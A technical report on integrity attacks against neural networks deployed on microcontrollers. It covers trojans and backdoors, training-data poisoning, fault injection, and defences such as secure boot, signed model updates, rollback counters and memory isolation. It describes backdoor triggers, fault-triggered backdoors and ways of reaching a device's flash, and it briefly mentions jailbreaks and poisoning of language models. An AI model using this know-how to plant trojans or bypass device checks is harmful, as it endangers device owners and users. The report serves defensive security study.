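# Integrity attacks on neural networks deployed to microcontrollers: trojans, poisoning and fault injection

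## How a neural network runs on a microcontroller

An integrity attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to the model, or to the computation it performs, that makes its outputs wrong in a way the adversary wants. This report covers very small networks that run on microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside sensors, wearables, locks and medical devices. These chips have kilobytes of working memory and clock speeds in megahertz, and engineers call machine learning on them TinyML. A stranger can often walk up to such a device and open the case, which almost nobody can do to a server. How much damage the stranger can do depends largely on where the chip stores the network's numbers and for how long.

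A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The stored numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training sets the weights, and inference means running the finished network on a new input.

### The chip

A microcontroller holds processor, memory and input/output together on one small chip. David, Duke and colleagues (2020), in *TensorFlow Lite Micro*, the design paper for Google's software for running networks on such chips, put the number of microcontrollers in the world at over 250 billion and the typical price at less than a few dollars. Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TinyML Security*, compared a few microcontroller boards with larger machines:

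| Device | Memory | Storage | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 (single-board computer) | 8 GB | up to 2 TB | 2.4 GHz |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 (phone) | 8 GB | 512 GB | 3.2 GHz |
| NUCLEO-L4R5ZI (microcontroller board) | 640 KB | 2 MB | 120 MHz |
| CY8CPROTO-062-4343W (microcontroller board) | 1 MB | 2 MB | 150 MHz |
| DISCO-F746NG (microcontroller board) | 340 KB | 1 MB | 216 MHz |

The phone's clock is only about 27 times faster than the first microcontroller board's, but the phone has more than 12,000 times as much memory and about 250,000 times as much storage. Huckelberry and colleagues describe the gap in memory and computing power as two to three orders of magnitude, but by their own figures the memory gap is more than four.

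Microcontrollers also use far less power than larger processors. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (Saha, Sandha and Srivastava, 2022) lists 250 watts for a cloud graphics processor, 8 for a phone and 0.1 to 0.3 for a microcontroller. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) defines TinyML more strictly, as using less than one milliwatt. The boards that researchers usually test draw far more than that while computing, so they can meet this limit only as an average that includes long idle periods.

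Even very basic microcontrollers can run a neural network. *Deep Microcompression* (2026) put a classifier on an ATmega328P. The classifier used 16 KB of weights and about 10 KB of code, and one inference took 2.8 seconds.

Many of these chips also lack an operating system, a file system, virtual memory and hardware for fractional (floating-point) arithmetic. Without a file system, the network has to be part of the program, and without floating-point hardware, it has to compute with whole numbers. Because there is no operating system, there is often nothing to stop one piece of software from accessing another's memory.

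### Two kinds of memory

Microcontrollers have two main memories. Flash stores the program and the network's weights, and keeps them when the power is off. SRAM, the working memory, holds the values the chip is currently computing, which are lost without power.

A network has to fit within both the flash and the SRAM of a board. Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2022), in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, tested five standard TinyML models on four boards. One model, a 300.6 KB network that detects whether a person is in view, was small enough for the 1 MB of flash on every board. However, it could not run on the board with 128 KB of SRAM because its intermediate results needed more memory than that.

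Most devices do not store intermediate results in flash, because flash is slow to write and wears out. *Design-Space Exploration of Distributed Neural Networks in Low-Power Wearable Nodes* (2025) reports that on one common wearable chip, writing a single 32-bit word to flash takes 41 microseconds, during which the processor is halted, and the flash lasts about 10,000 write cycles. A device that wrote its working values to flash on every frame would destroy the memory within hours. The resulting division between flash and working memory matters a good deal for attacks.

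### From training to flash

Training happens elsewhere, on a machine with plenty of memory. A converter then turns the trained network into a compact file that lists the operations in order, together with their weights. TensorFlow's *Build and convert models* recommends turning that file into an array of bytes in the C programming language and compiling it into the program, since many microcontrollers have nowhere to put a file. The array ends up in read-only program memory. Google gives the size of the core software that runs the model as 16 KB on a small Arm processor. (The software has changed its name from TensorFlow Lite Micro to LiteRT for Microcontrollers, though Google's *LiteRT converter for TensorFlow models* notes that many tools still carry the old one.)

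That software is an interpreter. It reads the list of operations from the model and calls a ready-made routine for each. David and colleagues chose this design partly so that makers could update models in the field. The model occupies one continuous stretch of memory, and an update can replace only that stretch. The alternative is to compile the network into machine code, as the compiler *te-comp* (2026) does, placing code and weights together in flash. Replacing a compiled model generally means replacing the whole program. An interpreted model is easier to replace, both for the maker and for an attacker who can write to flash.

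### Quantisation

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. Most TinyML models store 8-bit integers in their place, which cuts the size of the weights to a quarter and lets the chip use cheap integer arithmetic. This conversion is quantisation. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, give the usual formula:

q = round(r/S) + Z

Here r is the original number, q is the integer that the chip stores, S is the scale (the change in r per integer step) and Z is the zero-point (the integer that represents zero). An 8-bit signed integer runs from −128 to 127.

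If a layer's weights lie between −0.635 and 0.635, dividing 0.635 into 127 steps gives a scale S of 0.005. The zero point Z is 0 for weights. A weight of 0.3137 becomes 0.3137/0.005 = 62.74, which rounds to 63. In the chip's calculations, 63 represents 63 × 0.005 = 0.315, so the weight has changed by 0.0013. Rounding changes each weight in the layer by at most half a step, and a well-quantised network loses little accuracy from it. The number format also limits how far a fault can change a weight, which is one reason security researchers care about it.

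The values that pass between layers, called activations, have their own scale (S) and zero-point (Z). If a layer's outputs run from 0 to 5.1, setting S = 0.02 and Z = −128 uses all 256 integers. An output of 0 becomes −128, 1.0 becomes −78 and 5.1 becomes 127. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* allows activations any zero-point in the 8-bit range but fixes the zero-point of weights at 0. Fixing it at 0 makes inference faster, because a non-zero value would add an input-dependent term to every sum, and the chip would have to compute that term at each inference.

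### One inference, step by step

Zhang and colleagues measured five models. The simplest, which detects two spoken words, takes up 18.7 KB and needs about 336,000 multiply-and-add operations per inference.

At start-up, the application sets aside a block of SRAM, called the arena, for everything the model computes. To run the model, the application writes the input, numbers derived from the microphone signal, into the arena. It then calls the interpreter, which works through the operations in order.

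The first layer is a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over the input, multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them at each position, and adds up the products. For example, an activation of −78 stands for 1.0, as above, and subtracting its zero-point gives 50. Multiplying by a weight of 63 gives 3,150. Each unit of this product is worth 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, so the product stands for 0.315, which is correct. Because 3,150 does not fit into 8 bits, the chip keeps the running sum in a wider number and scales the total back down to 8 bits at the end. The layer's bias, a constant that it adds to each sum, is a 32-bit integer in the same units, so the chip can add it directly to the total.

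The chip then applies a simple rule, called an activation function, to each sum. A common one replaces every negative value with zero. Without an activation function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can. Converters often merge this step into the layer before it so that the chip reads and writes memory less often.

A second layer, which is fully connected, multiplies all of these results by more weights and produces one number for each class. The classes are the words the model is trained to recognize and any others the designer included. Finally, the softmax function turns these numbers into scores that add up to roughly one. In Google's format, the scores are multiples of 1/256.

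After the network produces its scores, ordinary program code turns them into a decision. It picks the highest score, perhaps checks it against a threshold, and lights a lamp or opens a lock. An adversary who wants the lock open can attack the weights, the arithmetic, the scores or the final comparison.

On an 80 MHz chip, the whole run took 48.9 milliseconds with the interpreter and a small operating system. Arithmetic took up nearly all of that time. Zhang and colleagues' plain C version, without Arm's optimised routines, took 488 milliseconds.

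### What lasts and what passes

During those 48.9 milliseconds, the processor copies each weight from flash into a register, one of the few slots where it does arithmetic, and soon overwrites the copy with the next value. Changing the weight in flash makes every later inference use the wrong value, while changing the copy in the register affects only one multiplication.

Activations have no permanent copy. The interpreter reuses the arena by writing one layer's results over those of an earlier layer once they are no longer needed. *Right In-Place (RiP) Convolution* (2026) shows how flexible this placement is. Its method rearranged the activations of eleven image models on two small boards and cut peak activation memory by 12.5 to 33.3 per cent, without changing the flash contents or a single bit of the outputs.

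The interpreter also stores some of its own records in the arena for as long as it runs, so an error in them could corrupt many inferences and then disappear at the next restart.

| Place | What it holds | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | Weights, program code | Until someone rewrites the flash |
| Reserved part of the arena (SRAM) | The interpreter's own records | Until a restart |
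| Reused part of the arena (SRAM) | Input, activations, scores | Until other values overwrite it, usually within one inference |
| Registers | The weight, activation and sum in use | Usually a few clock cycles |

An adversary can either make a persistent change to flash or cause a transient fault. The change to flash keeps working without further effort, but it leaves altered bytes that an inspector could find. A transient fault may leave no trace in the chip, but the adversary has to be there with equipment at the right instant. Even a brief fault can do harm, for example by opening a lock.

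### Fixed models and models that learn

Most deployed models stay fixed between updates. The dominant paradigm in TinyML is to train a model elsewhere and then deploy it, according to *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026). Google states that its microcontroller software does not support on-device training, and *TinyUDE* (2026) describes such training as "far less developed" than inference.

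Networks can also be trained on the microcontroller itself. Pavan and colleagues surveyed about 70 works on this, most published after 2023. The usual reason for doing it is that conditions in use differ from the training data. For example, a user may want to add their own wake word, or a heart monitor may have to learn one person's rhythm. Memory is the main obstacle, because training has to store intermediate results and corrections that inference doesn't need to keep. In *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026), a small image model needed about 750 KB of memory for training and 235 KB for inference alone.

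Designers usually get around this by freezing most of the network and training only a small final part. The frozen part can stay in flash like any fixed model. The part that learns has to be writable, and in the thumb-sized device all of the weights sat in RAM during training. The table above needs correcting for such a device, because the device's weights are also working data. Training on the device also gives an adversary another way to attack, because anyone who controls the training data can influence the weights without touching the chip.

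### What integrity means

Security specialists classify harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. The glossary entry for *information security* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines confidentiality as keeping to the authorised limits on access and disclosure, integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and availability as timely and reliable access. For a lock that opens to its owner's voice, copying the model out of it breaches confidentiality, crashing the chip so that the lock responds to nobody attacks availability, and making it open to a burglar's voice attacks integrity.

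Huckelberry and colleagues rate reading a device's memory as a threat to confidentiality alone, but rate writing to that memory and injecting faults as high threats to both integrity and availability. The double rating makes sense because a failed attempt to alter a model may stop it from working.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines an integrity violation broadly, as any deliberate interference that makes a machine learning system produce the predictions the adversary wants. This includes evasion, in which the adversary leaves the model unchanged and feeds it a deceptive input. The burglar might play a carefully distorted recording that the lock's network, working as built, mistakes for the owner. Evasion, which has a huge literature of its own, exploits errors that the network already makes.

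An integrity attack in the narrower sense changes the model or its computation, which hardware access makes possible. In principle, it is easy to distinguish from a deceptive input by running the input that fooled the device through a clean copy of the model on a sound chip. If the clean copy makes the same mistake, the input was deceptive, but if it gives the right answer, the weights, the program or the arithmetic on the device had changed.

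Trojans are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Many need both a changed model and a special input, which partly blurs the line between attacks on the model and attacks on its input. Comparison with a clean copy still separates the two, because the clean copy has never learned the trigger and responds to a trigger phrase as it would to any other noise. A buyer whose model arrived with the trojan already inside has no clean copy to compare it with.

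## Who the adversary is and what the attacks are for

Security researchers write a threat model in advance to specify what the adversary can access and when, how much they know, how long their change lasts, and what they want. For example, whether a clean copy of a trojaned model exists depends on when the adversary tampered with it.

In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) consider a neural network running on a microcontroller in a remote sensor, a wearable or a medical device. The adversary gains access only after deployment, in person, over a network or both, and then changes the model's parameters (its weights and the other numbers it learned in training) or its architecture (the arrangement of its layers). This threat model includes trojans, poisoning and fault injection. Paul and Zuzak also assume that the chip is too small to run a second application alongside the network, which excludes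 attacks from a malicious app on the same processor.

Trojans and poisoning usually come from whoever controls training, and most microcontrollers never train. An adversary who starts after deployment would therefore have to retrain a copy of the model on another machine, then write it into flash or pass it off as an update. They can skip this only if the model trains on the device, because they can then feed it bad data.

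Faults fit the definition less well. Flipping a bit in flash changes a parameter, but making the processor skip one instruction can produce a wrong answer without changing the parameters or the architecture.

### Adversaries with more reach

Huckelberry and colleagues assume a more capable attacker, who can access the device physically or remotely, can send any packet on its network, and has the tools for complex physical attacks. Their survey covers eleven attacks on hardware, software and models, and several of them, such as eavesdropping and inferring training data from a model's outputs, don't affect integrity. Such broad assumptions help a survey avoid missing attacks, but they are less useful for judging a particular product because few real adversaries can do all of this; someone forging packets from another continent, for example, can't also probe the chip.

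In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026), the adversary acts twice. First, someone involved in training or distributing the model plants a backdoor, or trojan. The device then works normally until the adversary comes close to it and triggers the backdoor by disturbing the chip, for example with an electromagnetic pulse. After deployment, the adversary needs no login, network connection or software on the device. They do need the model's weights and structure, an identical chip to practise on, and a way to get near the right device at the right time.

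| | Paul and Zuzak | Huckelberry and colleagues | Hommes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Physical, remote or both | Physical or remote, with any network packet | Supply chain, then physical proximity |
| Time | After deployment only | Before or after deployment | Both before and after |
| Knowledge of the model | Left open | Varies by attack | Weights and structure |
| Persistence | Lasting changes and faults | Lasting changes and faults | Lasting backdoor, brief fault to activate it |
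| Goal | Chosen errors or general degradation | These, plus theft and disruption | Mainly a wrong answer of the adversary's choice |

A check that works against one of these adversaries can fail against another. A user who compared the model in flash with the maker's original file would detect the change made by Paul and Zuzak's adversary if the new weights were still there. The same comparison would miss the backdoor in Hommes and colleagues' case if it was inserted during training, because the maker's file would contain it too.

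Some adversaries can change a network's weights by controlling a sensor, without access to the chip. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) studied neural networks that monitor industrial equipment for signs of a cyber attack. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal behaviour drifts over time. An adversary who controls some of the sensors can fake their signals while the detector is learning, so that it later overlooks a real attack.

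### Knowledge and persistence

NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the adversary has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little or nothing about the system and can only use the model as an ordinary user would. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and regards white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

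That ranking makes sense for a model on somebody else's server, but it is less convincing for a model on a device the adversary holds. Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez (2024), in *Model theft attack against a tinyML application*, assumed an attacker with unrestricted physical access and full knowledge of the chip's design and memory layout. They used a software flaw they had deliberately added to copy the entire model from a small processor that lacked memory protection. In NIST's terms, such a thief becomes a grey-box adversary, who has the model's weights and structure but not its training data. The missing data may not matter much, because one version of Hommes and colleagues' backdoor needs none.

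The adversary in *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) has temporary access to a device but can't see the model's weights or structure. This adversary knows that the model uses 8-bit integers, feeds it inputs and watches how the device reacts. The aim is to learn enough to design, for example, a licence-plate sticker that hides a car from a parking-fee detector. This is evasion, because the attack doesn't change the model. It also scales unusually well, since a sticker that fools one device should fool every other device with the same model.

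An attack's persistence is separate from the attacker's knowledge. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists persistence among the basic properties of an attack. For language models, it classes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) as transient attacks by users, and poisoning and backdoors as persistent attacks from the supply chain. These pairings need not hold on a microcontroller, where a user with a debugging cable may be able to rewrite the weights permanently, and a supply-chain adversary may rely on a fault that lasts for an instant.

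### Who distrusts whom

A company that sells a device containing a valuable model usually distrusts the people who hold the device. They may be competitors who want to copy the model, thieves who want to get past it, or paying customers who would gain from its mistakes. A driver who parks in front of a parking sensor may gain from the sensor's mistakes too. The natural defence is to lock the device's memory so that nobody outside the company can read or change it.

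Paul and Zuzak consider the opposite case, in which the user distrusts the model's owner. The user has licensed the model and can see only its inputs and outputs. "Black box" in their paper therefore describes the defender's access, and they don't specify how much the attacker knows. The owner could refuse to help the user check the model, for fear of revealing how it makes decisions, or could rig the check to hide changes the owner had made.

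*Michscan* lets the user check a model without the owner's cooperation, but the user still has to trust the first copy. It compares the chip's power consumption with a recording made in a trusted environment before deployment, using a model assumed to be untampered. If the owner put a trojan in the model before delivering it, the recording would also come from the trojaned model, and the chip would pass.

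A year later, the same researchers assumed in *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) that the user, rather than the adversary, has physical access. The user owns the hardware and can attach measuring equipment to it, while the adversary has no administrative access either and sends deceptive inputs. The adversary may be the model's owner, or someone working with the owner, and so may know every weight. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer builds a vendor's network into a driver-assistance camera under a restrictive licence.

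A vendor's protections against its customers can leave those customers with no way to inspect the device. For example, a lock that stops a customer from reading the weights also stops the customer from checking whether the vendor, or anyone else, has altered them.

### What the adversary wants

Getting past an access control is the clearest case of targeted misclassification. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) illustrates a face-recognition backdoor with a make-up trigger. The system recognises the attacker correctly until they put on the make-up, then mistakes them for an authorised person and lets them in. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that ordinary objects also work as triggers, so an attacker only has to wear or hold one and doesn't need to tamper with the camera's data during the attack.

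Many face recognition systems first run a separate network to decide whether the camera sees a live person or a photograph, and an attacker can target that network instead of the one that recognises the face. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes planting a trigger in the first network through its training data, which opens a way in that only the attacker can use.

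General degradation is a cruder goal, and it has been the usual one for physical attacks. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical fault attacks on neural networks in embedded hardware. Fifteen aimed at misclassification and two at stealing the model. They count none of the 17 as targeted, meaning that it forced an answer the attacker chose, although one attack could steer predictions towards several classes.

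Researchers disagree on how to classify general degradation. Paul and Zuzak treat it as an integrity attack. NIST classifies poisoning that makes a model unreliable for everyone as an availability attack, and Hommes and colleagues say that ordinary fault attacks mainly compromise availability. The distinction matters when comparing surveys, but it matters little to the owner of a heart monitor, who will notice if the monitor stops working but may not realize it needs replacing if it keeps giving wrong answers.

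Suppressed detection lies between the two. The adversary wants the device to keep working but miss one thing. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) poisons an object detector's training data so that the detector overlooks anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. The detector should still see people if only the colour or only the bear is present. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) covers the same goal, as well as making the detector mislabel an object or report one that isn't there.

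Detectors for microcontrollers are often simpler than these. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a standard set of tests for small devices, includes a person-detection model that takes up 325 KB and fits on most 32-bit microcontrollers. The model answers either "person" or "no person", and the paper describes it as relevant to smart doorbells and occupancy sensors. To hide a person from such a model, the adversary has to change its answer from "person" to "no person", without having to suppress a box at the right place in a crowded picture.

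Adversaries may also want to hide a machine fault. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) trained a model to find voltage problems in a simulated electricity network. Their backdoored model reported faulty conditions as normal when the trigger was present. They also describe attacks that raise false alarms, which waste maintenance work, and attacks that send the repair crew to the wrong place. Their model includes a text encoder far too large for a microcontroller, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the attack would work on one. An attacker could still have the same goal when targeting a small vibration sensor on a pump.

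### Why average accuracy hides a targeted failure

Suppose a person detector sees 10,000 events in a month, and in 50 of them the person wears the trigger. The adversary's model gets all 50 wrong, so the attack success rate is 100 per cent. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.5 percentage points (50/10,000), so a model that was 95 per cent accurate would still be at least 94.5 per cent accurate.

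The drop is usually smaller, because the clean model would have got some of the 50 wrong anyway. The MLPerf Tiny person detector is about 86 per cent accurate. At that rate it would have been right on about 43 of the 50, so the drop is 0.43 points.

Chance alone can produce a difference of this size. If each event is independent, the standard error of the accuracy over 10,000 events is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0035,

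or 0.35 percentage points. For the difference between two separate months it is √2 times as large, about 0.49 points. Two months with the same clean model would therefore differ by more than half a point about three times in ten. An owner who watched only the monthly average would have no reason to suspect anything.

MLPerf Tiny's official tolerance is even wider. To allow for quantisation and rounding differences between chips, the benchmark accepts versions of the person detector with accuracy as low as 80 per cent. A drop from 86 to 80 per cent means 600 more errors in 10,000 events, twelve times as many as the adversary needs.

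A laboratory test would show even less. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so the 50 failures would not occur. Testers could measure accuracy on triggered inputs separately, but only if they knew the trigger.

A backdoor may still be noticeable through its side effects. Jean and Kuniyilh's clean model had an accuracy of 0.87 on ordinary data, and the backdoored one had 0.84. That three-point loss is six times the largest drop the 50 triggered events could cause. General degradation is easier to notice because it is meant to lower average accuracy.

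### Where the three classes overlap

A single attack can easily belong to two of the three classes, trojan, poisoning and fault injection, and occasionally to all three. They overlap because "trojan" describes how a model behaves, while "poisoning" and "fault injection" describe what somebody did to it.

Poisoning is the best-known way to plant a trojan, and both the T-shirt and face-spoofing attacks use it. Poisoning can also make a model worse at recognising one class, or all of them, without any trigger. Paul and Zuzak mainly use "poisoning" in this second sense.

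An attacker can also plant a trojan by causing brief faults in the computation while a network is training. In *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021), the network learned from the faulty values, which made their effect permanent in its weights. The attacker could then fool it with specially made inputs without causing another fault. *DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to large image networks and reached a success rate of up to 98.3 per cent. Both attacks need access to the machine that trains the model, which is seldom the microcontroller.

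Hommes and colleagues instead use the fault as the trigger. When they plant the backdoor through training data, their attack combines poisoning, a trojan and fault injection. It also doesn't fit the standard classification well. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both training data and test inputs, but this one doesn't change the input. A fault on the chip would count as an attack on the platform, which NIST leaves to traditional cybersecurity.

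Martínez-Mejía and colleagues, like most researchers, use "trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably. The meaning of "poisoning" is less settled. According to Porsia and colleagues, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) also uses it for altering a model's parameters or replacing the whole model. By that definition, someone who overwrites the model in a finished device's flash memory has poisoned it without corrupting any training data.

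Counts of published attacks depend heavily on such choices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 papers on attacks against models that run on phones and other small devices, and classified only two under integrity. Both concern phone apps. The review sorted each paper by its main technical contribution, and its overview lists backdoors under two headings. Its search also required phrases such as "TinyML" or "on-device inference", which a paper on faulting a chip may not use. The integrity literature is probably much larger than two papers, since Hommes and colleagues list 17 fault attacks.

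For a defender, how a trojan got in matters more than what it is called. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues warn that existing backdoor defences are built for poisoned data and do not protect well against backdoors planted by faults. Retraining the network on examples of their own attack cut the attack's success rate to about 5 per cent, but a defender has to know about the attack to do that. Hommes and colleagues note that nearly all backdoor defences also expect the trigger to be in the input. Inspecting everything shown to the camera will not reveal a trigger delivered as a pulse through the device's case.

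## Ways to reach the stored model, and how makers close them

To permanently change the model in a finished device, an adversary has to change the bytes in its flash memory. Microchip, a chip maker, lists the usual ways of doing this to firmware, the program stored on a chip. An adversary can use a debug port, send a forged update, exploit the software that starts or updates the device, reinstall an old version of the firmware, or tamper with the device during manufacture or transit. In most TinyML devices the model is part of the firmware, so the same methods can change the model.

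### Debug and programming ports

Engineers load programs onto a new chip and debug them through ports such as JTAG, SWD, UART and USB. If the maker leaves these ports open on the finished product, anyone who opens the case and has a suitable adapter can use them too. Huckelberry and colleagues cite researchers who extracted the memory of three Amazon products and several from Google, LG, Samsung and Asus, through debug ports or by copying the flash directly.

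An attacker who can read and write the flash can copy the model, alter a few weights and write it back, leaving the rest of the device working as before. An attacker who can only write may have to replace the whole firmware, which is much harder to do without the owner noticing. Blocking reads therefore helps protect integrity as well as confidentiality.

Locks inside the chip are a better defence than cutting the port off the circuit board, which doesn't help much because someone with the right equipment can reattach it. On STMicroelectronics' STM32 chips, for example, one setting stops debug ports from reading the memory while still allowing firmware updates, and another prevents marked regions of flash from being written or erased. Huckelberry and colleagues consider these locks practical for TinyML but warn that they vary from chip to chip. On chips with the small Cortex-M0+ processor,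 the write lock covers at most 4 KB of flash, which is too little for even the 18.7 KB two-word detector described earlier.

### Forged updates

Huckelberry and colleagues score each attack on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale on which 10 is the most severe. A malicious model update scores 7.5, overwriting flash through a port scores 6.1, and fault injection scores 5.7. The update scores highest partly because an attacker on the device's network can carry it out without physical access to the device.

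Many TinyML update systems do little to stop this. Minerva, for example, relies on a checksum, a short number that the device recalculates to detect bits lost in transit. This catches accidental errors, but an attacker can compute the correct checksum for a forged file. Minerva also sends the firmware unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can copy the model without physical access to a device.

### How a device checks its firmware

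Makers use digital signatures to prevent forgery. The device checks them when an update arrives and every time it starts (secure boot).

1. The maker generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and puts the public key in every chip, in memory that the factory can write only once.
2. For each release, the maker computes a hash of the firmware, a fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. It signs the hash with the private key and attaches the signature.
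3. When the chip starts, it first runs a small program called a bootloader. The bootloader computes the hash of the firmware in flash and uses the public key to check the signature against it.
4. If the two match, the bootloader starts the firmware. Otherwise it refuses.

Trusted Firmware-M, open-source security software for Arm microcontrollers, has used a 256-bit hash and a 3,072-bit signature key for this. If an attacker changes even one weight, say from 63 to 62, the hash no longer matches the signature, and nobody can make a valid new one without the private key.

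Secure boot fails if an adversary can replace the bootloader or the public key, so Nordic Semiconductor's *Secure boot* requires makers to store both where nobody can change them. This bootloader often checks a second one, which checks the main program. Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust.

Updates go through the same check. In NXP's *tfm_bl2_demo*, the device writes new firmware to a spare flash slot, and the bootloader swaps it into the main slot only if its hash and signature are valid. This is safe, but the second slot takes up a lot of memory. Huckelberry and colleagues mention a keyword-spotting model that needs 687 KB of a 1 MB flash, which leaves no room for a second copy. *Design of the Secure Smart Scooter with Automatic Lane Detection* (2026) describes the alternative, a single slot, which leaves more space for firmware but makes installation less safe.

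The scooter is designed to check firmware using a secret key in its secure storage. If the same key can both create and check the proof of authenticity, anyone who extracts it can forge updates for every device that shares it. A chip that checks signatures needs only the public key, which cannot be used to forge updates.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key approved exactly these bytes. It doesn't prove that the model behaves well, so a model trojaned during training still gets a valid signature. Secure boot checks the firmware only at start-up. If someone alters the flash of a sensor that runs for a year without restarting, the bootloader won't detect the change until the next restart, up to a year later. The check is also code, and researchers have bypassed it by injecting faults.

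### Models stored outside the firmware

If the model is compiled into the firmware, the firmware's signature covers it. But if the maker stores and updates the model separately, as the interpreter design allows, the firmware's signature doesn't cover the weights. An adversary could then replace the model, perhaps with one that contains a trojan, without changing the program, and the device would still pass secure boot.

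The model therefore needs its own signature, which the device has to check when the model arrives and again at start-up. *Threat Modeling for Enhancing Security of IoT Audio Classification Devices* (2025) proposes the first check, in which a server signs each new model and the device verifies the signature before installing it.

RIOT-ML, a version of the RIOT operating system for TinyML, can update even a single layer of a network. If each layer had only its own signature, an adversary could combine genuine layers from different releases into a network the maker never tested. A signed list of which layers belong together would prevent this.

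Signatures can't protect weights that the device trains itself, because the maker can't sign their new values in advance. A signature can still protect the frozen part of such a network.

### Rollback

An old release's signature stays valid, so an adversary can reinstall a release with a known flaw and it will pass the signature check. In a model, the flaw might be a blind spot that the maker has since fixed by retraining. For example, if a sticker fooled a parking sensor before the retraining, restoring the old model makes the sticker work again.

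The usual defence is a counter in the chip. Each release carries a number covered by its signature, and the bootloader rejects any release whose number is lower than the counter. The device raises the counter after accepting a newer release. Trusted Firmware-M requires a counter that only goes up, keeps its value without power and never wraps round to zero. It also recommends a separate counter for each piece of software that the maker can update independently. A model stored separately would need its own counter, since otherwise an adversary could restore an old model under new firmware.

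Some chips have no trusted counter. According to Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, the main danger arises when the bootloader can't protect its version record from the software it starts. An attacker who takes over that software remotely can then reinstall an old but valid version.

Makers sometimes want to go back to an old version themselves. The audio-device paper recommends that the server be able to restore an earlier, trusted model if the current one turns out to be faulty or compromised. A strict version counter would block this, but the maker can sign the old model again with a new, higher number. An adversary can't do this without the private key.

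### Software flaws and memory isolation

A bug in the code that handles network messages may let an outsider run their own code on the chip. Huckelberry and colleagues think TinyML devices offer few such openings because they have little reason to run services for outsiders, and they expect remote attacks to come mainly through communication and update code. But on a chip where all the software shares one memory, a single serious bug in that code may be enough to reach the model.

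A memory protection unit (MPU), a part of the processor, limits the damage by checking each memory access against a short table of rules. The rules can, for example, stop the network code from writing to the model's memory. They also have to keep that code from accessing the controls for erasing flash and the table itself.

Arm's TrustZone-M goes further and divides the whole chip into a secure world and a normal world. According to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), code in the normal world can't access secure memory, and it can call secure functions only at entry points the secure world has set up. Storing the model in secure memory would therefore protect it from a bug in normal-world network code.

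Some newer Cortex-M chips have TrustZone-M, which was designed for microcontrollers, so Huckelberry and colleagues' claim that TinyML-class chips lack TrustZone is too broad. It is true of the two processors they name, the Cortex-M0 and M0+, and the M0 also lacks an MPU.

### What Trusted Firmware-M protects

Trusted Firmware-M runs in the secure world, and its general threat model mainly concerns protecting that world. Protected assets include cryptographic keys, secure code and data, logs, and the availability of secure services. The threats include altered or outdated normal-world software, and normal-world programs that try to read or change secure data.

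In Trusted Firmware-M's threat model, the danger scores 9.0 (critical) if the normal world starts before the secure side has finished setting up the isolation, but altering the normal-world software scores only 3.5 (low). Huckelberry and colleagues gave 6.1 to a very similar attack, overwriting a device's flash. The 3.5 and the 6.1 both assume an easy physical attack that needs no special privileges, but Trusted Firmware-M rates the harm to integrity as low and Huckelberry and colleagues rate it as high. The higher rating makes more sense for a lock with its model in the normal world, because the model decides who gets in. Makers can add items to the list of things to protect, and a maker of such a lock should add the model.

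The Trusted Firmware-M threat model excludes attacks that only stop the normal world from starting, and it leaves many details to each chip's maker. A separate document on physical attacks tells device makers to decide how strong an attack they need to withstand and choose a chip accordingly, with hardened software as a second line of defence. Ac6's copy of the rollback document also excludes hardware attacks that modify the chip's own flash. Makers who install Trusted Firmware-M still have to deal with attackers who have a laser or a pulse generator.

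### What the protections cost

Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that secure boot is readily available on ordinary microcontrollers and adds little overhead. They consider constant encryption of the memory too expensive for TinyML. For software protections, they collected these sizes:

| Software | Storage needed |
|---|---|
| AES (encryption) | Under 1 KB |
| ECDH (agreeing on a shared key) | Just over 1 KB |
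| Signed updates in RIOT-ML, with networking and cryptography | About 55 KB |
| Mbed TLS (encrypted internet connections) | 45 to 300 KB |
| Networking software that Mbed TLS needs | About 40 KB |

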